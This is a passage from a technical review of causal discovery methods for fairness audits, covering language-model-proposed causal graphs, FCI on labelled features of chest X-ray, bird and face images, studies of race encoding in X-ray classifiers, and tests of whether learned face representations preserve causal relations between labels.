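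The standard version of GoT-CD never uses the data. Nagesh and colleagues ran it five times with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on each of two medical graphs. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, GoT-CD averaged 0.69. Asking the model about every pair of variables scored 0.59, and asking it about the effects of one variable at a time scored 0.65. On a graph of heart disease in newborns, all the methods scored much lower, and GoT-CD scored highest with 0.30.

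They then examined the one path in the Alzheimer's graph that a fairness audit would need, Sex→Brain volume→Score on a cognitive test. With the true graph and 100 simulated records, the total effect of sex on the score was −0.572 (95 percent interval −0.695 to −0.440). Only three of the 15 graphs that the three methods produced led to the conclusion that sex had a negative effect. None of those three graphs came from GoT-CD, the most accurate method overall.

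In four of its five runs, GoT-CD returned a graph with no arrows out of sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. In the fifth it drew a false direct arrow, and the interval for the effect included zero. The merged graph had an arrow out of sex in four runs, but in three of them the model deleted it during editing, when told to remove arrows with weak justification. Editing improved the average accuracy of the graphs but removed arrows that the audit needed. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume barely lowers the F1 score, because it is one of 19 arrows, but it removes the whole effect.

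Asking the language model about every pair of variables led to different mistakes. Four of five runs produced a false direct arrow from sex to the test score, and in one run the estimated effect had the wrong sign. GES, which builds its graph from the data, reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. It found nine paths from sex to the score, with large effects that mostly cancelled out, and the effect along the true path had the wrong sign.

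This is one path in one simulated dataset, and newer language models might recover it. But the case gives auditors a reason to distrust a good overall score, whether the graph comes from a language model or from data.

### Asking only for the order

A third study, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), gives the language model an easier task. It presents a system that writes fictional profiles of people after removing effects that the user considers unfair, such as a direct effect of sex on salary. The system needs a causal graph, so the study tested whether language models could propose one.

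Each model received a protected attribute and a shuffled list of other variables. Its task was to identify the background variables, which the attribute does not affect, and put the rest in causal order. For a hiring decision with gender as the protected attribute, the reference answer treats age as a background variable and orders the rest as education, experience, interview score and decision. A fixed template then drew every arrow from an earlier variable to a later one. Each model was tested five times on each of 12 graphs, with the variables listed in different orders.

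| Model | Pairs in the right order | Exact match with the reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 46% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 58% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 88% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 6 Astra | 96% | 85% |

Scores like these cannot be due to chance, because the hiring example has 325 possible answers and a random guess would be right about 0.3 percent of the time.

All nine of Astra's mismatches came from two of the graphs, and most of its answers there were reasonable. In a graph of employment and pay, it placed the type of employer before weekly hours, while the reference graph places weekly hours first. People may choose an employer that suits the hours they can work, or work the hours that their employer requires. Okanović and colleagues accept both readings because the variable names alone do not determine the order. Defining each variable more clearly would probably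 help more than using a better model.

The task is much easier than causal discovery because the template includes a direct arrow from the protected attribute to every later variable, so the model doesn't have to determine whether a direct effect exists. The test shows that a strong language model can often supply detailed tiers, but it gives no evidence that the model can distinguish a fair hiring process from an unfair one.

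### Memorised graphs

A language model may do well on a test because the correct graph was in its training data. The newborn heart-disease graph dates from the early 1990s and appears in many papers and software packages. Nagesh and colleagues also used Asia, an equally well-known eight-variable graph of lung disease. They warn that models may have been trained on both graphs, and they included the Alzheimer's graph because it is less widely available.

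The language models' scores don't look like the result of simple recall, since GPT-4o-mini did better on the less familiar Alzheimer's graph than on the heart-disease graph. But the heart-disease graph is almost twice as large, so the comparison doesn't properly test for memorisation, and the study didn't include a test that does.

The fairness graphs have a related problem. Zanna and Sano built their simulated labour market from causal links proposed in earlier fairness papers. A language model trained on those papers could score well by repeating their assumptions. Okanović and colleagues wrote ten of their 12 graphs themselves, so the models cannot have memorised them, but the researchers used a language model to help draft the examples. Astra's answers exactly matched these ten graphs 92 percent of the time and the two graphs based on real surveys 50 percent of the time. The difference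 comes entirely from the dispute about employers and working hours, so it doesn't prove that the drafting helped. Graphs written by people who had not consulted a language model would be a fairer test.

### Stereotypes as causal knowledge

Zanna and Sano also warn that language models may absorb social stereotypes from their training text and present them as causal knowledge, but they did not measure this. The nearest evidence is the false arrow from age to income, which they attribute to the models' tendency to give demographic variables too much causal influence. Age probably affects income in most real labour markets, so the mistake need not reflect a stereotype. The models were applying general knowledge that was false in this dataset.

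General knowledge can mislead an audit even when it is accurate. Suppose two firms record the same variables, but one pays women less than men in the same job and the other pays them equally. A language model given only the names of the variables cannot tell the firms apart. If it draws an arrow from sex to pay because such discrimination is common, the audit will wrongly find discrimination at the second firm. If it leaves the arrow out, as GoT-CD usually did with the arrows from sex, the audit will miss the discrimination at the first. Zanna and Sano's method does use the data, but mainly to decide which questions to put to the language model.

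A researcher could also simulate both firms, give the two datasets the same variable names, and count how often a method draws the arrow for each, which none of these studies did. If the method drew the arrow equally often for both, its output would reflect the language model's prior about firms in general.

An auditor could avoid much of this problem by taking only the order of the variables from the language model and determining from the data which arrows exist. Astra did well at ordering the variables, but this approach needs enough data. When Nagesh and colleagues added a measure of fit to GoT-CD, using 100 records, the F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.33 on the heart-disease graph but fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph.

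## Chest X-rays and facial expressions: which labelled features drive a classifier

The audits so far used tables with named columns, such as age or previous convictions. A chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and knowing whether a single pixel causes a diagnosis of pneumonia would be of little use. Sani and colleagues instead use labels that people have attached to the images, which record, for example, whether a radiologist saw fluid around the lungs. The auditor then runs FCI on the labels and the network's predictions, ruling out arrows from a prediction to a labelled feature.

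This rule puts an arrowhead at the prediction on every line that reaches it, which leaves four possible results for each feature:

| Line from feature to prediction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plain arrow (→) | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| Double-headed arrow (↔) | The feature is not a cause, but something unlabelled affects both |
| Arrow with a circle at the feature | The feature is a cause, or something unlabelled affects both, or both are true |
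| No line | The feature and the prediction are independent given some set of the other labels |

A plain arrow is weaker evidence of a direct effect here than in a PC graph, because FCI may also draw one when the cause acts through other features. The method assumes that a fairly simple function of recognisable features, labelled or not, approximates what the network does with the pixels.

The auditor needs the labels and the predictions but not the network itself. This helps when the owner keeps the model secret, as the developer of COMPAS does.

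### A missing circle

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. An imaginary person responds to some images and not to others, with these probabilities:

P(rectangle) = σ(0.75·Horizontal + 0.5·Circle)

P(response) = σ(−0.5 + 2.5·Vertical + 1.75·Circle)

Each shape variable is 1 if the shape is present and 0 if absent, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The person responds to 38 percent of images with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78 percent of those with only a circle, 88 percent of those with only a vertical bar and 98 percent of those with both. Rectangles have no effect on the response, but they are associated with it because they are more common in images with circles. Images with a horizontal bar are less likely to have a vertical one.

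They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to predict the response from the pixels of 5,000 images. It was right for 81 percent of 2,000 new images, about the best possible because the responses are partly random. They then left the circle out of the labels, to simulate a feature nobody had thought to label, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the prediction.

The result follows from two independences. Horizontal bars are independent of the prediction given vertical bars, and rectangles are independent of vertical bars given horizontal bars. FCI removes those two lines and is left with a ring:

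Vertical – Horizontal – Rectangle – Prediction – Vertical

The horizontal bar and the prediction are both neighbours of the rectangle, and they were independent when the rectangle was not held fixed, so the rectangle must be a collider, with arrowheads from both sides. By the same reasoning, the prediction is a collider between the rectangle and the vertical bar. The line between the rectangle and the prediction therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which in FCI's output means that rectangles do not affect the prediction and that an unlabelled feature affects both. The arrow from the vertical bar to the prediction has a circle at its tail, so the vertical bar remains a possible cause.

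An auditor who only measured associations would have listed rectangles among the features that drive the classifier. FCI excludes them and also shows that the list of labels is incomplete, although it can't identify the missing feature.

This warning appears only because circles in the simulation happen to also make rectangles more likely. If they didn't, rectangles would be independent of the prediction given the bars, and FCI would remove the line. The graph would then show no sign of the circle, even though the network relied on it just as much. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of double-headed arrows as evidence that the labels are complete.

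### Pneumonia and birds

For their X-ray study, Sani and colleagues used 239 images from a public collection of 108,948. A radiologist had marked 120 of the 239 as showing pneumonia, and the other 119 were controls whose reports recorded no findings. Software had extracted seven labels from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), effusion (fluid around the lungs), infiltration (abnormally dense lung tissue), mass, nodule and pneumothorax (air around a lung).

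A ResNet-18 reached a reported 74.55 percent accuracy on 50 test images, though 50 images can't give exactly that figure because each is worth two percentage points. With so few images, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 62 to 87 percent. Sani and colleagues then ran FCI on 100 bootstrap samples and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the most stable. Because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, Sani and colleagues concluded that the results support some confidence in the network.

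The choice of controls undermines this conclusion. An image with no findings should have a 0 for all seven labels, so any image with a 1 is a pneumonia case. Suppose half of the pneumonia images have the infiltration label, and the network responds only to a scanner mark, which appears on 75 percent of the pneumonia images and 25 percent of the controls. It would then predict pneumonia for 75 percent of the images with infiltration and 42 percent of those without. Holding the other six labels fixed would not remove the association, because none of them fully separates cases from controls. FCI would report infiltration as a possible cause, which the stability count includes.

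In some samples FCI drew plain arrows from the three features, which would rule out this explanation if every independence test were correct. But seven yes-or-no labels allow 128 combinations, and the 119 controls should all share one of them. That leaves 120 images for the other 127, so many of the tests relied on very few images. For the same reason, the lack of a stable line from nodules is weak evidence that the network ignores them. Bootstrapping doesn't fix the choice of controls, because every sample contains the same kind. A better control group would have included patients who had effusion or atelectasis but not pneumonia.

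In the bird study, which had more data, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs into nine groups of species. It correctly classified 86.57 percent of the test images. Of the 26 features, wing shape and wing pattern were the most consistently identified as causes or possible causes across 50 bootstrap samples, followed by tail shape. Neither study included a protected attribute, so both are demonstrations of the method rather than fairness audits.

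The bird photographs came with 312 yes-or-no labels, many of which excluded one another. A bird with a solid-coloured back, for example, can't also have a spotted one. Sani and colleagues merged such labels to simplify the computation and to avoid combinations that few or no images have. Merging also helps to meet the method's requirement that no feature determine another. To see why this matters, suppose two labels are different names for the same white patch on an X-ray and agree in almost every image. Among images with the same value for the first label, the second hardly varies, so a test finds no association between the second label and the prediction. The same happens to the first label among images with the same value for the second. FCI may then remove the lines connecting both labels to the prediction, even though the network relies on the patch they describe.

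In a fairness audit, one of the two labels may be the protected attribute. If nearly all the Muslim women in a set of photographs wore headscarves and nobody else did, no independence test could separate a network's response to the headscarf from its response to anything else about these women. Merging the two labels would meet FCI's requirements, but the auditor could no longer test which one the network responded to.

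### Labels compared with heat maps

Many tools for explaining image networks highlight parts of the image. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single image and marks the patches that counted for or against the predicted class. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Sani and colleagues applied both to their bird and X-ray networks.

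Both tools highlighted large parts of the bird or the lungs. If a map highlights a wing, the auditor can't tell whether the network responded to the wing's shape or its pattern. Effusion and pneumothorax can likewise affect the same part of the chest. Each map also explains only one image, whereas the FCI graph describes the network's behaviour across the whole set.

The comparison used a few selected images, and Sani and colleagues judged the results by eye. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true causes of the networks' predictions, so they could not check which explanation was correct. They suggest that editing the images realistically could eventually provide such a check.

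Heat maps also require no labels, an advantage that the comparison doesn't show. If a network relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, a heat map might highlight the marker, but a table of radiologists' findings would have no column for it. An auditor with access to the network could use heat maps to look for features that still need a label.

### Emotions in faces

*Causal Structure Learning of Bias for Fair Affect Recognition* (Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) applied FCI to a network that recognises emotions in photographs of people. It used 14,388 photographs from the internet. Annotators had labelled each one with an emotion (happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted or neutral) and the person's gender, race and age.

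FCI could not orient any lines without background knowledge when the table contained only the annotators' labels. Cheong and colleagues then added the network's predictions and ruled out arrows from the emotion label to gender, race or age, and arrows among those three. In the resulting graph, the only line to the prediction was a plain arrow from the emotion label. Gender and age were possible causes of the emotion label, and race was not connected to anything.

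They found it reassuring that only the emotion label directly affected the predictions, but took the lines from gender and age as a hint of bias in the labelling. Women made up 56 percent of the people in the photographs, 62 percent of those labelled happy and 27 percent of those labelled angry. Annotators may be quicker to see anger in a man's face, or the collection may contain more angry men, and the graph is consistent with either explanation.

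The result for race is doubtful. Asian people made up 15.5 percent of the sample but only 6.1 percent of the angry faces and 7.1 percent of the surprised ones. Even in the 2,876 test images, chance would rarely produce differences this large, so FCI's independence test may have missed a real association.

The arrow from the emotion label to the prediction can't be literally correct either. When the network classifies a new photograph, it receives the pixels, not the annotator's label. The label and the prediction are both effects of the same image, and Cheong and colleagues' own diagram of the experiment has no direct arrow between them. An arrow from label to prediction makes sense only if the label stands for the expression visible in the photograph. Likewise, the effusion label in the X-ray graphs has to stand for visible fluid.

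A stand-in works only as well as the labels are accurate. Suppose a network responds to effusion but not to heart size. Suppose also that half of the patients with an enlarged heart have effusion, compared with a tenth of the others, and that the labels miss one case of effusion in three. Among the images labelled as having no effusion, 25 percent of those with an enlarged heart actually show it, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The network's predictions will therefore still be associated with heart size after the auditor holds the effusion label fixed, and FCI will keep a line between the two that shouldn't be there.

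Biased labels can also make a network look fairer than it is. If annotators call women happy too readily and the network learns to do the same, men and women with the same label may receive similar predictions, in which case FCI removes the line from gender to the prediction. The bias then appears only in the line from gender to the label, where it is hard to distinguish from a real difference in expression. Separating the two would require a better record of what people felt, such as their own reports, which internet photographs don't come with.

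### Features named by crowd workers

Most image collections have no detailed labels at all. Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, pay people to create them, and use heat maps to decide which parts of an image need a label. (Later work asks a language model to propose the features instead.) The method has five steps:

1. A program highlights the pixels that contributed most to the network's prediction for each image.
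2. Crowd workers name the object in the highlighted area, and sometimes its parts, along with its colour and shape.
3. The auditor builds a causal graph for each class of image. One version uses a fixed template, in which an object affects its colour and shape, and all three may affect the prediction. The other uses a discovery algorithm that compares two variables at a time.
4. Linear regression estimates how strongly each named concept affects the prediction.
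5. The auditor uses these estimates to answer questions such as whether the prediction would change if the object were red.

Biswas and colleagues tested CHIME on two networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, using pictures of kitchen utensils and insects. They recruited 60 workers, who produced 565 annotations of 275 images. For the utensils, the researchers trained the networks on deliberately biased pictures so that they would know what CHIME should find. For example, dinner cutlery was bronze on a black background, fish slices were on green, and teaspoons were on yellow.

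CHIME recovered some of these planted biases. With the template and Inception V3, the five strongest concepts for dinner cutlery included light bronze and black, and those for teaspoons included yellow. For fish slices, the list included blue but not green. Blue was the background of a few odd pictures that the researchers had added as noise. They found the planted shapes harder to recover than the colours, probably because workers could describe a shape in several ways.

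Two further checks were less encouraging. The first tested whether a network predicted the class more often for images with the strongest concepts than for images with the weakest. On average, this held for 38 to 57 percent of the images, depending on the network and the type of graph. For the second, Biswas and colleagues collected new pictures of the strongest concepts from the web. The networks ranked the expected class first for 34 to 41 percent of these pictures, and first or second for 68 to 74 percent. If the networks had only three classes, random guessing would score 33 and 67 percent.

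The template also does little causal discovery, because it includes an arrow from every concept to the prediction before anyone has looked at the data. Planting biases is a good way to test an audit, but the planted biases involved spoons, so the study doesn't show whether crowd workers would reliably name the features of people that matter in a fairness audit, such as skin tone or signs of age, or whether their own stereotypes would affect the labels.

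### Race in X-rays

Some information in an image may be impossible for people to label. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

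The researchers could not find out which features the networks used. Predicting race from the diagnostic labels gave an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.61, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Covering the regions that heat maps had highlighted reduced the AUC but did not remove the signal. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They even recognised race in filtered images that the radiologists could no longer identify as X-rays.

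In an audit like the pneumonia study, a network could therefore respond to race even if none of the seven findings is a proxy for it. The auditor could add a column for self-reported race to the table to test whether race and the prediction are associated given the findings. But a line between them in the resulting graph would not establish that the network recognises race and uses it in its diagnoses.

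Gichoya and colleagues suggested that diagnostic models use race. An earlier version of their study froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its representations. The layer could predict race, so they inferred that the disease network had learned about race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) showed that this inference fails. On one large dataset, the test gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 for a disease network, 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a network with random weights. The test shows that the representation retains information about race, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

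Glocker and colleagues also found that the disease network's error rates differed between racial groups. For the label "no finding", the differences largely disappeared when they compared groups with similar ages and rates of disease. A gap remained for effusion, and on one of the two datasets the network was worse at detecting it in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

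Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion after training 3,456 models. Models whose representations contained more information about a protected attribute tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion and 0.82 for age in models that predict "no finding". These are correlations across models, so a third factor, such as the training settings, could affect both quantities. Age also affects disease, so a good diagnostic model may need features that reveal it.

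The stronger evidence comes from changing how the models were trained. Some methods that remove group information from the representations also reduced the gaps in error rates, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on new data.

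More recent work has not settled the dispute. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, conclude from earlier studies that diagnostic models use race little, if at all. In their own experiment, they cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs before training. On data from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the model's representations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, and diagnostic performance barely changed. Cropping made no difference to the AUC for race on data from the original hospital.

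Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no significant difference between racial groups in how well the models ranked images with a disease above images without it. However, false alarm rates differed between the groups when the same decision threshold was used for everyone. At one hospital, the rates differed significantly in 107 of the models. In the typical model there, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy images than the group with the fewest. At the other hospital, the rates differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100.

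These false alarms would produce a line between race and the prediction in an FCI graph. Among images without the disease, patients of different races receive different predictions, so holding the disease label fixed does not make race and the prediction independent. In 88 of the 117 models, the difference remained significant when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, with X-rays taken from the same angle. They state that their tests do not identify the cause. The same pattern appeared when they processed the images with a network with random weights and trained only the final classifier, so it can arise even when the network has not learned to recognise race.

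One possible cause is other visible differences between the groups' X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a program that compares two sets of X-rays and puts the differences into words. When its developers compared images that a classifier had confidently identified as coming from White or Asian patients, the differences included implanted ports and the position of breathing tubes, which probably reflect hospital practice more than anatomy. This doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the tubes. In heart ultrasound, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex, and apparently predicted it by detecting known confounders.

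Radiologists can see and label ports and tubes, unlike race, so an auditor could add these devices to the table and run FCI again. If the line between race and the prediction disappeared, the devices would be a plausible explanation for the false alarms. If it remained, the auditor would still not know whether the network was responding to race or to something else that nobody had labelled.

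## Face images: do a network's representations keep the causal order of the labels?

A network that predicts several attributes of a face can compute a separate representation for each one, such as one list of numbers for gender and another for facial hair. In people, gender affects facial hair. Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, asked whether the two lists keep that causal relation. Networks tend to learn every correlation in their training images, including those that lead to biased predictions, and Wang and Boddeti hoped that causal discovery on the representations could help reduce the harm.

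Wang and Boddeti appear to have been the first to compare the causal relation between representations with the relation between labels, though others had already looked for causal direction in image features. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) introduced a trained detector called the neural causation coefficient (NCC) and used it to sort features of photographs into likely causes and likely effects of an object's presence. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) reported that, in all 20 object classes, the features that looked most like effects were more closely tied to the object itself than those that looked most like causes. Wang and Boddeti had an easier starting point than an auditor of unlabelled images, because each representation can be named after the label its network learns to predict.

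### Cause and effect with only two variables

As with nationality and income in the fraud example, conditional independence tests cannot orient the arrow when there are only two variables. Any joint distribution factors both as P(X)·P(Y|X) and as P(Y)·P(X|Y), so an analyst must assume some asymmetry between causes and effects to choose a direction, as LiNGAM does.

*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) proposed RECI, an easy-to-compute method for inferring which of two variables causes the other. RECI puts both variables on the same scale, predicts each from the other and compares the average squared errors. Under the paper's assumptions, the error is smaller when predicting the effect from the cause.

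For example, suppose a cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The effect rises with a slope of 0.5 over the first half of that range and 1.5 over the second, so it also runs from 0 to 1, apart from a little added noise with variance v. Predicting the effect from the cause gives an average squared error of v. Predicting the cause from the effect gives a squared error of v divided by the square of the slope, which is 4v on the shallow half and 0.44v on the steep half, or about 2.2v on average. RECI correctly identifies the cause because the error is lower when predicting from it.

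The theorem behind RECI requires that the two variables have no common cause, that the noise be small, and that the distribution of the cause have no special relation to the slope. If fewer than 16 percent of the cases in the example fell in the shallow half, RECI would give the wrong direction. If the relation were a straight line, the two errors would be equal in the limit of small noise, and RECI could not determine the direction.

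### How NCINet reaches a verdict

Wang and Boddeti built a detector called the neural causal inference network (NCINet). It takes a set of paired representations, X and Y, and classifies their relation as X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. The third class covers unrelated pairs and pairs that share only a hidden common cause.

Nobody has a large collection of real representations with known causal directions, so they trained NCINet on artificial ones. A program generates a vector x at random, computes y from it with one of five kinds of function and adds noise. In other examples it computes x from y, adds a hidden common cause or leaves the two unrelated. Each training round uses 1,000 new sets of 100 pairs. NCINet then works as follows:

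1. A shared encoder converts both vectors into a common form.
2. A second encoder extracts any pattern that helps to predict the verdict and averages it over the 100 pairs.
3. A regression branch predicts each vector from the other, as RECI does, and passes on the two errors and their ratio.
4. A classifier combines the results of steps 2 and 3 into a verdict.

During training, an adversary tries to identify the kind of function from the second encoder's output, and the encoder is penalized when the adversary succeeds. This discourages NCINet from learning clues that work for only one kind of function, since nobody knows which kind would describe real representations.

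To test NCINet, they left one kind of function out of training and measured its accuracy on that kind. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for vectors of eight numbers. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Method | Linear | Squares | Bilinear | Spline | Neural network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCINet | 64.16 | 81.13 | 89.73 | 71.33 | 69.53 | 75.17 |
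| RECI | 42.73 | 89.66 | 92.02 | 71.49 | 60.23 | 71.43 |
| NCC | 52.64 | 83.93 | 85.66 | 77.03 | 56.56 | 71.16 |
| Bivariate fit | 34.89 | 54.76 | 53.69 | 77.79 | 38.26 | 51.88 |
| Additive noise model | 31.87 | 32.49 | 32.94 | 33.66 | 33.08 | 32.81 |

NCINet's lead over RECI comes entirely from the linear and neural-network functions. RECI scores low on linear functions, as its theory predicts. The adversary made little difference. In a single run, it raised NCINet's average from 74.83 to 75.33 percent, a gain smaller than the 1-point standard deviation between runs.

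### Choosing images to fit a causal table

The true causal relations between most facial attributes are unknown, so Wang and Boddeti imposed their own. They wrote a table of probabilities for two labels, such as how likely each wall colour is for each floor colour. A program drew pairs of labels from the table and picked an existing image to match each pair. Wang and Boddeti then trained a separate network for each label on the chosen images, and took each network's representation from the layer just before its final classifier.

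They split the pairs of representations into groups and ran NCINet on each group. Causal consistency is the share of groups in which the causal relation NCINet inferred matches the one between the labels, averaged over ten training rounds after the networks have converged.

The first dataset, 3D Shapes, contains 480,000 computer-generated images, and the two labels were floor colour and wall colour. The second, CASIA-WebFace, contains 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. The researchers added their own labels to these photographs and used the visibility of the forehead and whether the mouth was open. Each test set had 2,000 images.

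| Imposed relation | Consistency, 3D Shapes | Consistency, faces |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Y→X | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| X→Y, with a hidden common cause | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Y→X, with a hidden common cause | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Neither causes the other (two graphs) | 0.83 and 0.79 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Wang and Boddeti conclude that learned representations can satisfy the same causal relations as their labels under controlled conditions. The results for 3D Shapes fit this conclusion well, but on faces, NCINet was wrong for 91 percent of the groups when the imposed relation was simply X→Y. Wang and Boddeti acknowledge in their slides that consistency decreases in more complex scenarios.

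The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the dataset. On faces, RECI returned "neither" for almost every group, so it scored 1.00 on the two graphs without a causal relation and about zero on the other four. NCC scored zero on those same two graphs and between 0.32 and 0.74 on the rest. An auditor could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same pair of networks, depending on the detector.

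We can also infer little from high consistency about how newly trained networks would behave. All the groups for a given relation come from the same two networks, and if each group had 100 pairs, as in NCINet's training, there were only 20 groups. The study's standard deviations measure variation between neighbouring rounds of training. When Wang and Boddeti tried four network architectures on the faces, the results for the plain X→Y and Y→X relations changed more than those for the other relations.

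Consistency rose as the networks trained and then levelled off. It fell when they overfitted, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Wang and Boddeti infer that representations with more predictive power also keep the causal relations better. A simple explanation is that a good predictor's representation is close to a copy of its label, so two good predictors reproduce the pattern between the labels. This doesn't fully explain the effect of overfitting, because consistency also fell on the training images, whose labels an overfitted network predicts very well. NCINet may need variation within each category, which overfitting can remove.

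### Smiling and eyes

Wang and Boddeti also tested 10,000 face photographs without imposing any relation between the two labels, smiling and eye visibility. A separate method that uses only the labels suggested that smiling weakly affects eye visibility, with a strength of about 0.2. NCINet found the same causal direction in about 20 percent of the groups and no causal relation in the other 80 percent.

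The NCINet paper describes the representations as following the same trend as the labels, but by its own measure consistency was only about 0.2. The data also provided little information, because the eyes are open in 94 percent of the labelled photographs. A group of 100 would contain about six people with closed or hidden eyes, and NCINet could easily miss a real effect in so few cases.

Another test used the labels for smiling and narrow eyes in CelebA, a different collection of face images. The label-based method again identified smiling as the cause, and NCINet agreed in 82 percent of the groups. NCC agreed in 1 percent and RECI in none. RECI had classified every group as unrelated because its cut-off for a causal relation, chosen on other data, was too high for these representations. When required to choose a direction, it also identified smiling as the cause in most groups.

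Wang and Boddeti acknowledge that NCINet and competing methods perform poorly when a causal relation is weak, because a weak relation is hard to distinguish from none. They also could not directly control the strength of the relations they imposed. This is a serious limitation for fairness audits, where a protected attribute may have a modest influence that affects many people. A result of "neither" might mean only that the effect was too small for NCINet to detect.

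### Where the direction comes from

A table of two labels does not show which label the program drew first. Suppose the program sets X to "yes" with probability 0.6, then sets Y to "yes" with probability 0.8 if X is "yes" and 0.3 if X is "no". Both labels are "yes" in 48 percent of cases and "no" in 28 percent, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 12 percent. Drawing Y first and then X with the same three probabilities produces the same percentages. Because the program chooses images only by their labels, the networks would receive the same mix of images either way, and no detector could tell the two procedures apart.

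An analyst can recover the direction only if the table is lopsided in some way and they assume that causes tend to produce tables of that shape. The label-based method makes such an assumption. *Entropic Causal Inference* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the noise in the true direction has few possible values or low entropy.

For example, let X take the values 0, 1 and 2 in 50, 30 and 20 percent of cases. Y equals X with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to the next value, going from 2 back to 0. Generating Y from X needs noise with only two values, "stay" and "move". To generate X from Y instead, the noise must make X equal Y 91 percent of the time when Y is 0, 71 percent when Y is 1 and 73 percent when Y is 2. A single noise variable needs at least four values to produce all three percentages, so the simpler noise points to X as the cause.

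Kocaoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose X and Y each have n values, the probabilities are drawn at random, and the function is not a special case. The noise in the wrong direction then almost always needs at least n(n − 1) values, so the true direction is identifiable if its noise has fewer. *Entropic Causal Inference* (Compton and Kocaoglu, 2021) extends the guarantee to almost all models in which the entropy of the noise does not grow with the number of values. Such guarantees are most useful for variables with many values, and the face labels have only a few.

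Wang and Boddeti wrote their tables by hand and used the entropic method to check that the sampled labels had the intended relation. When NCINet then finds the same direction in the representations, this shows that training the networks preserved an asymmetry in the table. It doesn't show that the same kind of asymmetry reveals causes in ordinary photographs. Whether someone smiles or wears a hat depends on the weather, the occasion, the photographer and much else, so the noise in the true direction may not be simple.

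If two yes-or-no labels are both coded as 0 and 1, the one with the more uneven split always has the smaller regression error, so RECI would always call it the effect. Most CelebA labels have very uneven splits. Something similar may have influenced the direction that RECI found between smiling and narrow eyes, although RECI was applied to the representations, not the labels themselves.

### What an arrow between representations means

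In Wang and Boddeti's own equations, each representation is a function of the image:

x = h_X(image)

y = h_Y(image)

Here h_X and h_Y are the two trained networks. Replacing the representation x with other numbers would not change y, because h_Y never receives x. If cause is defined in terms of interventions, neither representation causes the other. They are associated because they have a common cause, the image.

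The literally correct verdict for every pair in the experiment is therefore "neither", which NCINet can return. But causal consistency counts this verdict as a mistake whenever there is an arrow between the labels. NCINet's training data are different, because in the examples with an arrow the program does compute one vector from the other. Its 75 percent accuracy on those data is weak evidence of how it behaves when both vectors come from an image.

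Blöbaum and colleagues note a similar problem with measurement error. If an instrument records a cause imprecisely, the true value is a hidden common cause of the reading and the effect, and the reading does not cause the effect. Representations are much like imprecise readings of the labels, so an arrow between two representations makes most sense as a claim about their labels. But an auditor who has trained a predictor for each label already has the labels and could apply a two-variable test to them directly.

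Wang and Boddeti acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, a direct causal relation looks the same as an association produced by hidden confounding. They proceed anyway, arguing that people often infer causes correctly from observation alone. But people usually know something about what they observe, such as that a hat can hide a forehead, while NCINet receives only two lists of numbers.

If a network used its representation of gender as an input when predicting facial hair, an arrow from gender to facial hair would literally mean that one representation affects the other. An engineer could test this by changing the gender representation and measuring the effect on the facial hair representation. The separate predictors in this study have no such connection.

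### Matching the data and being fair

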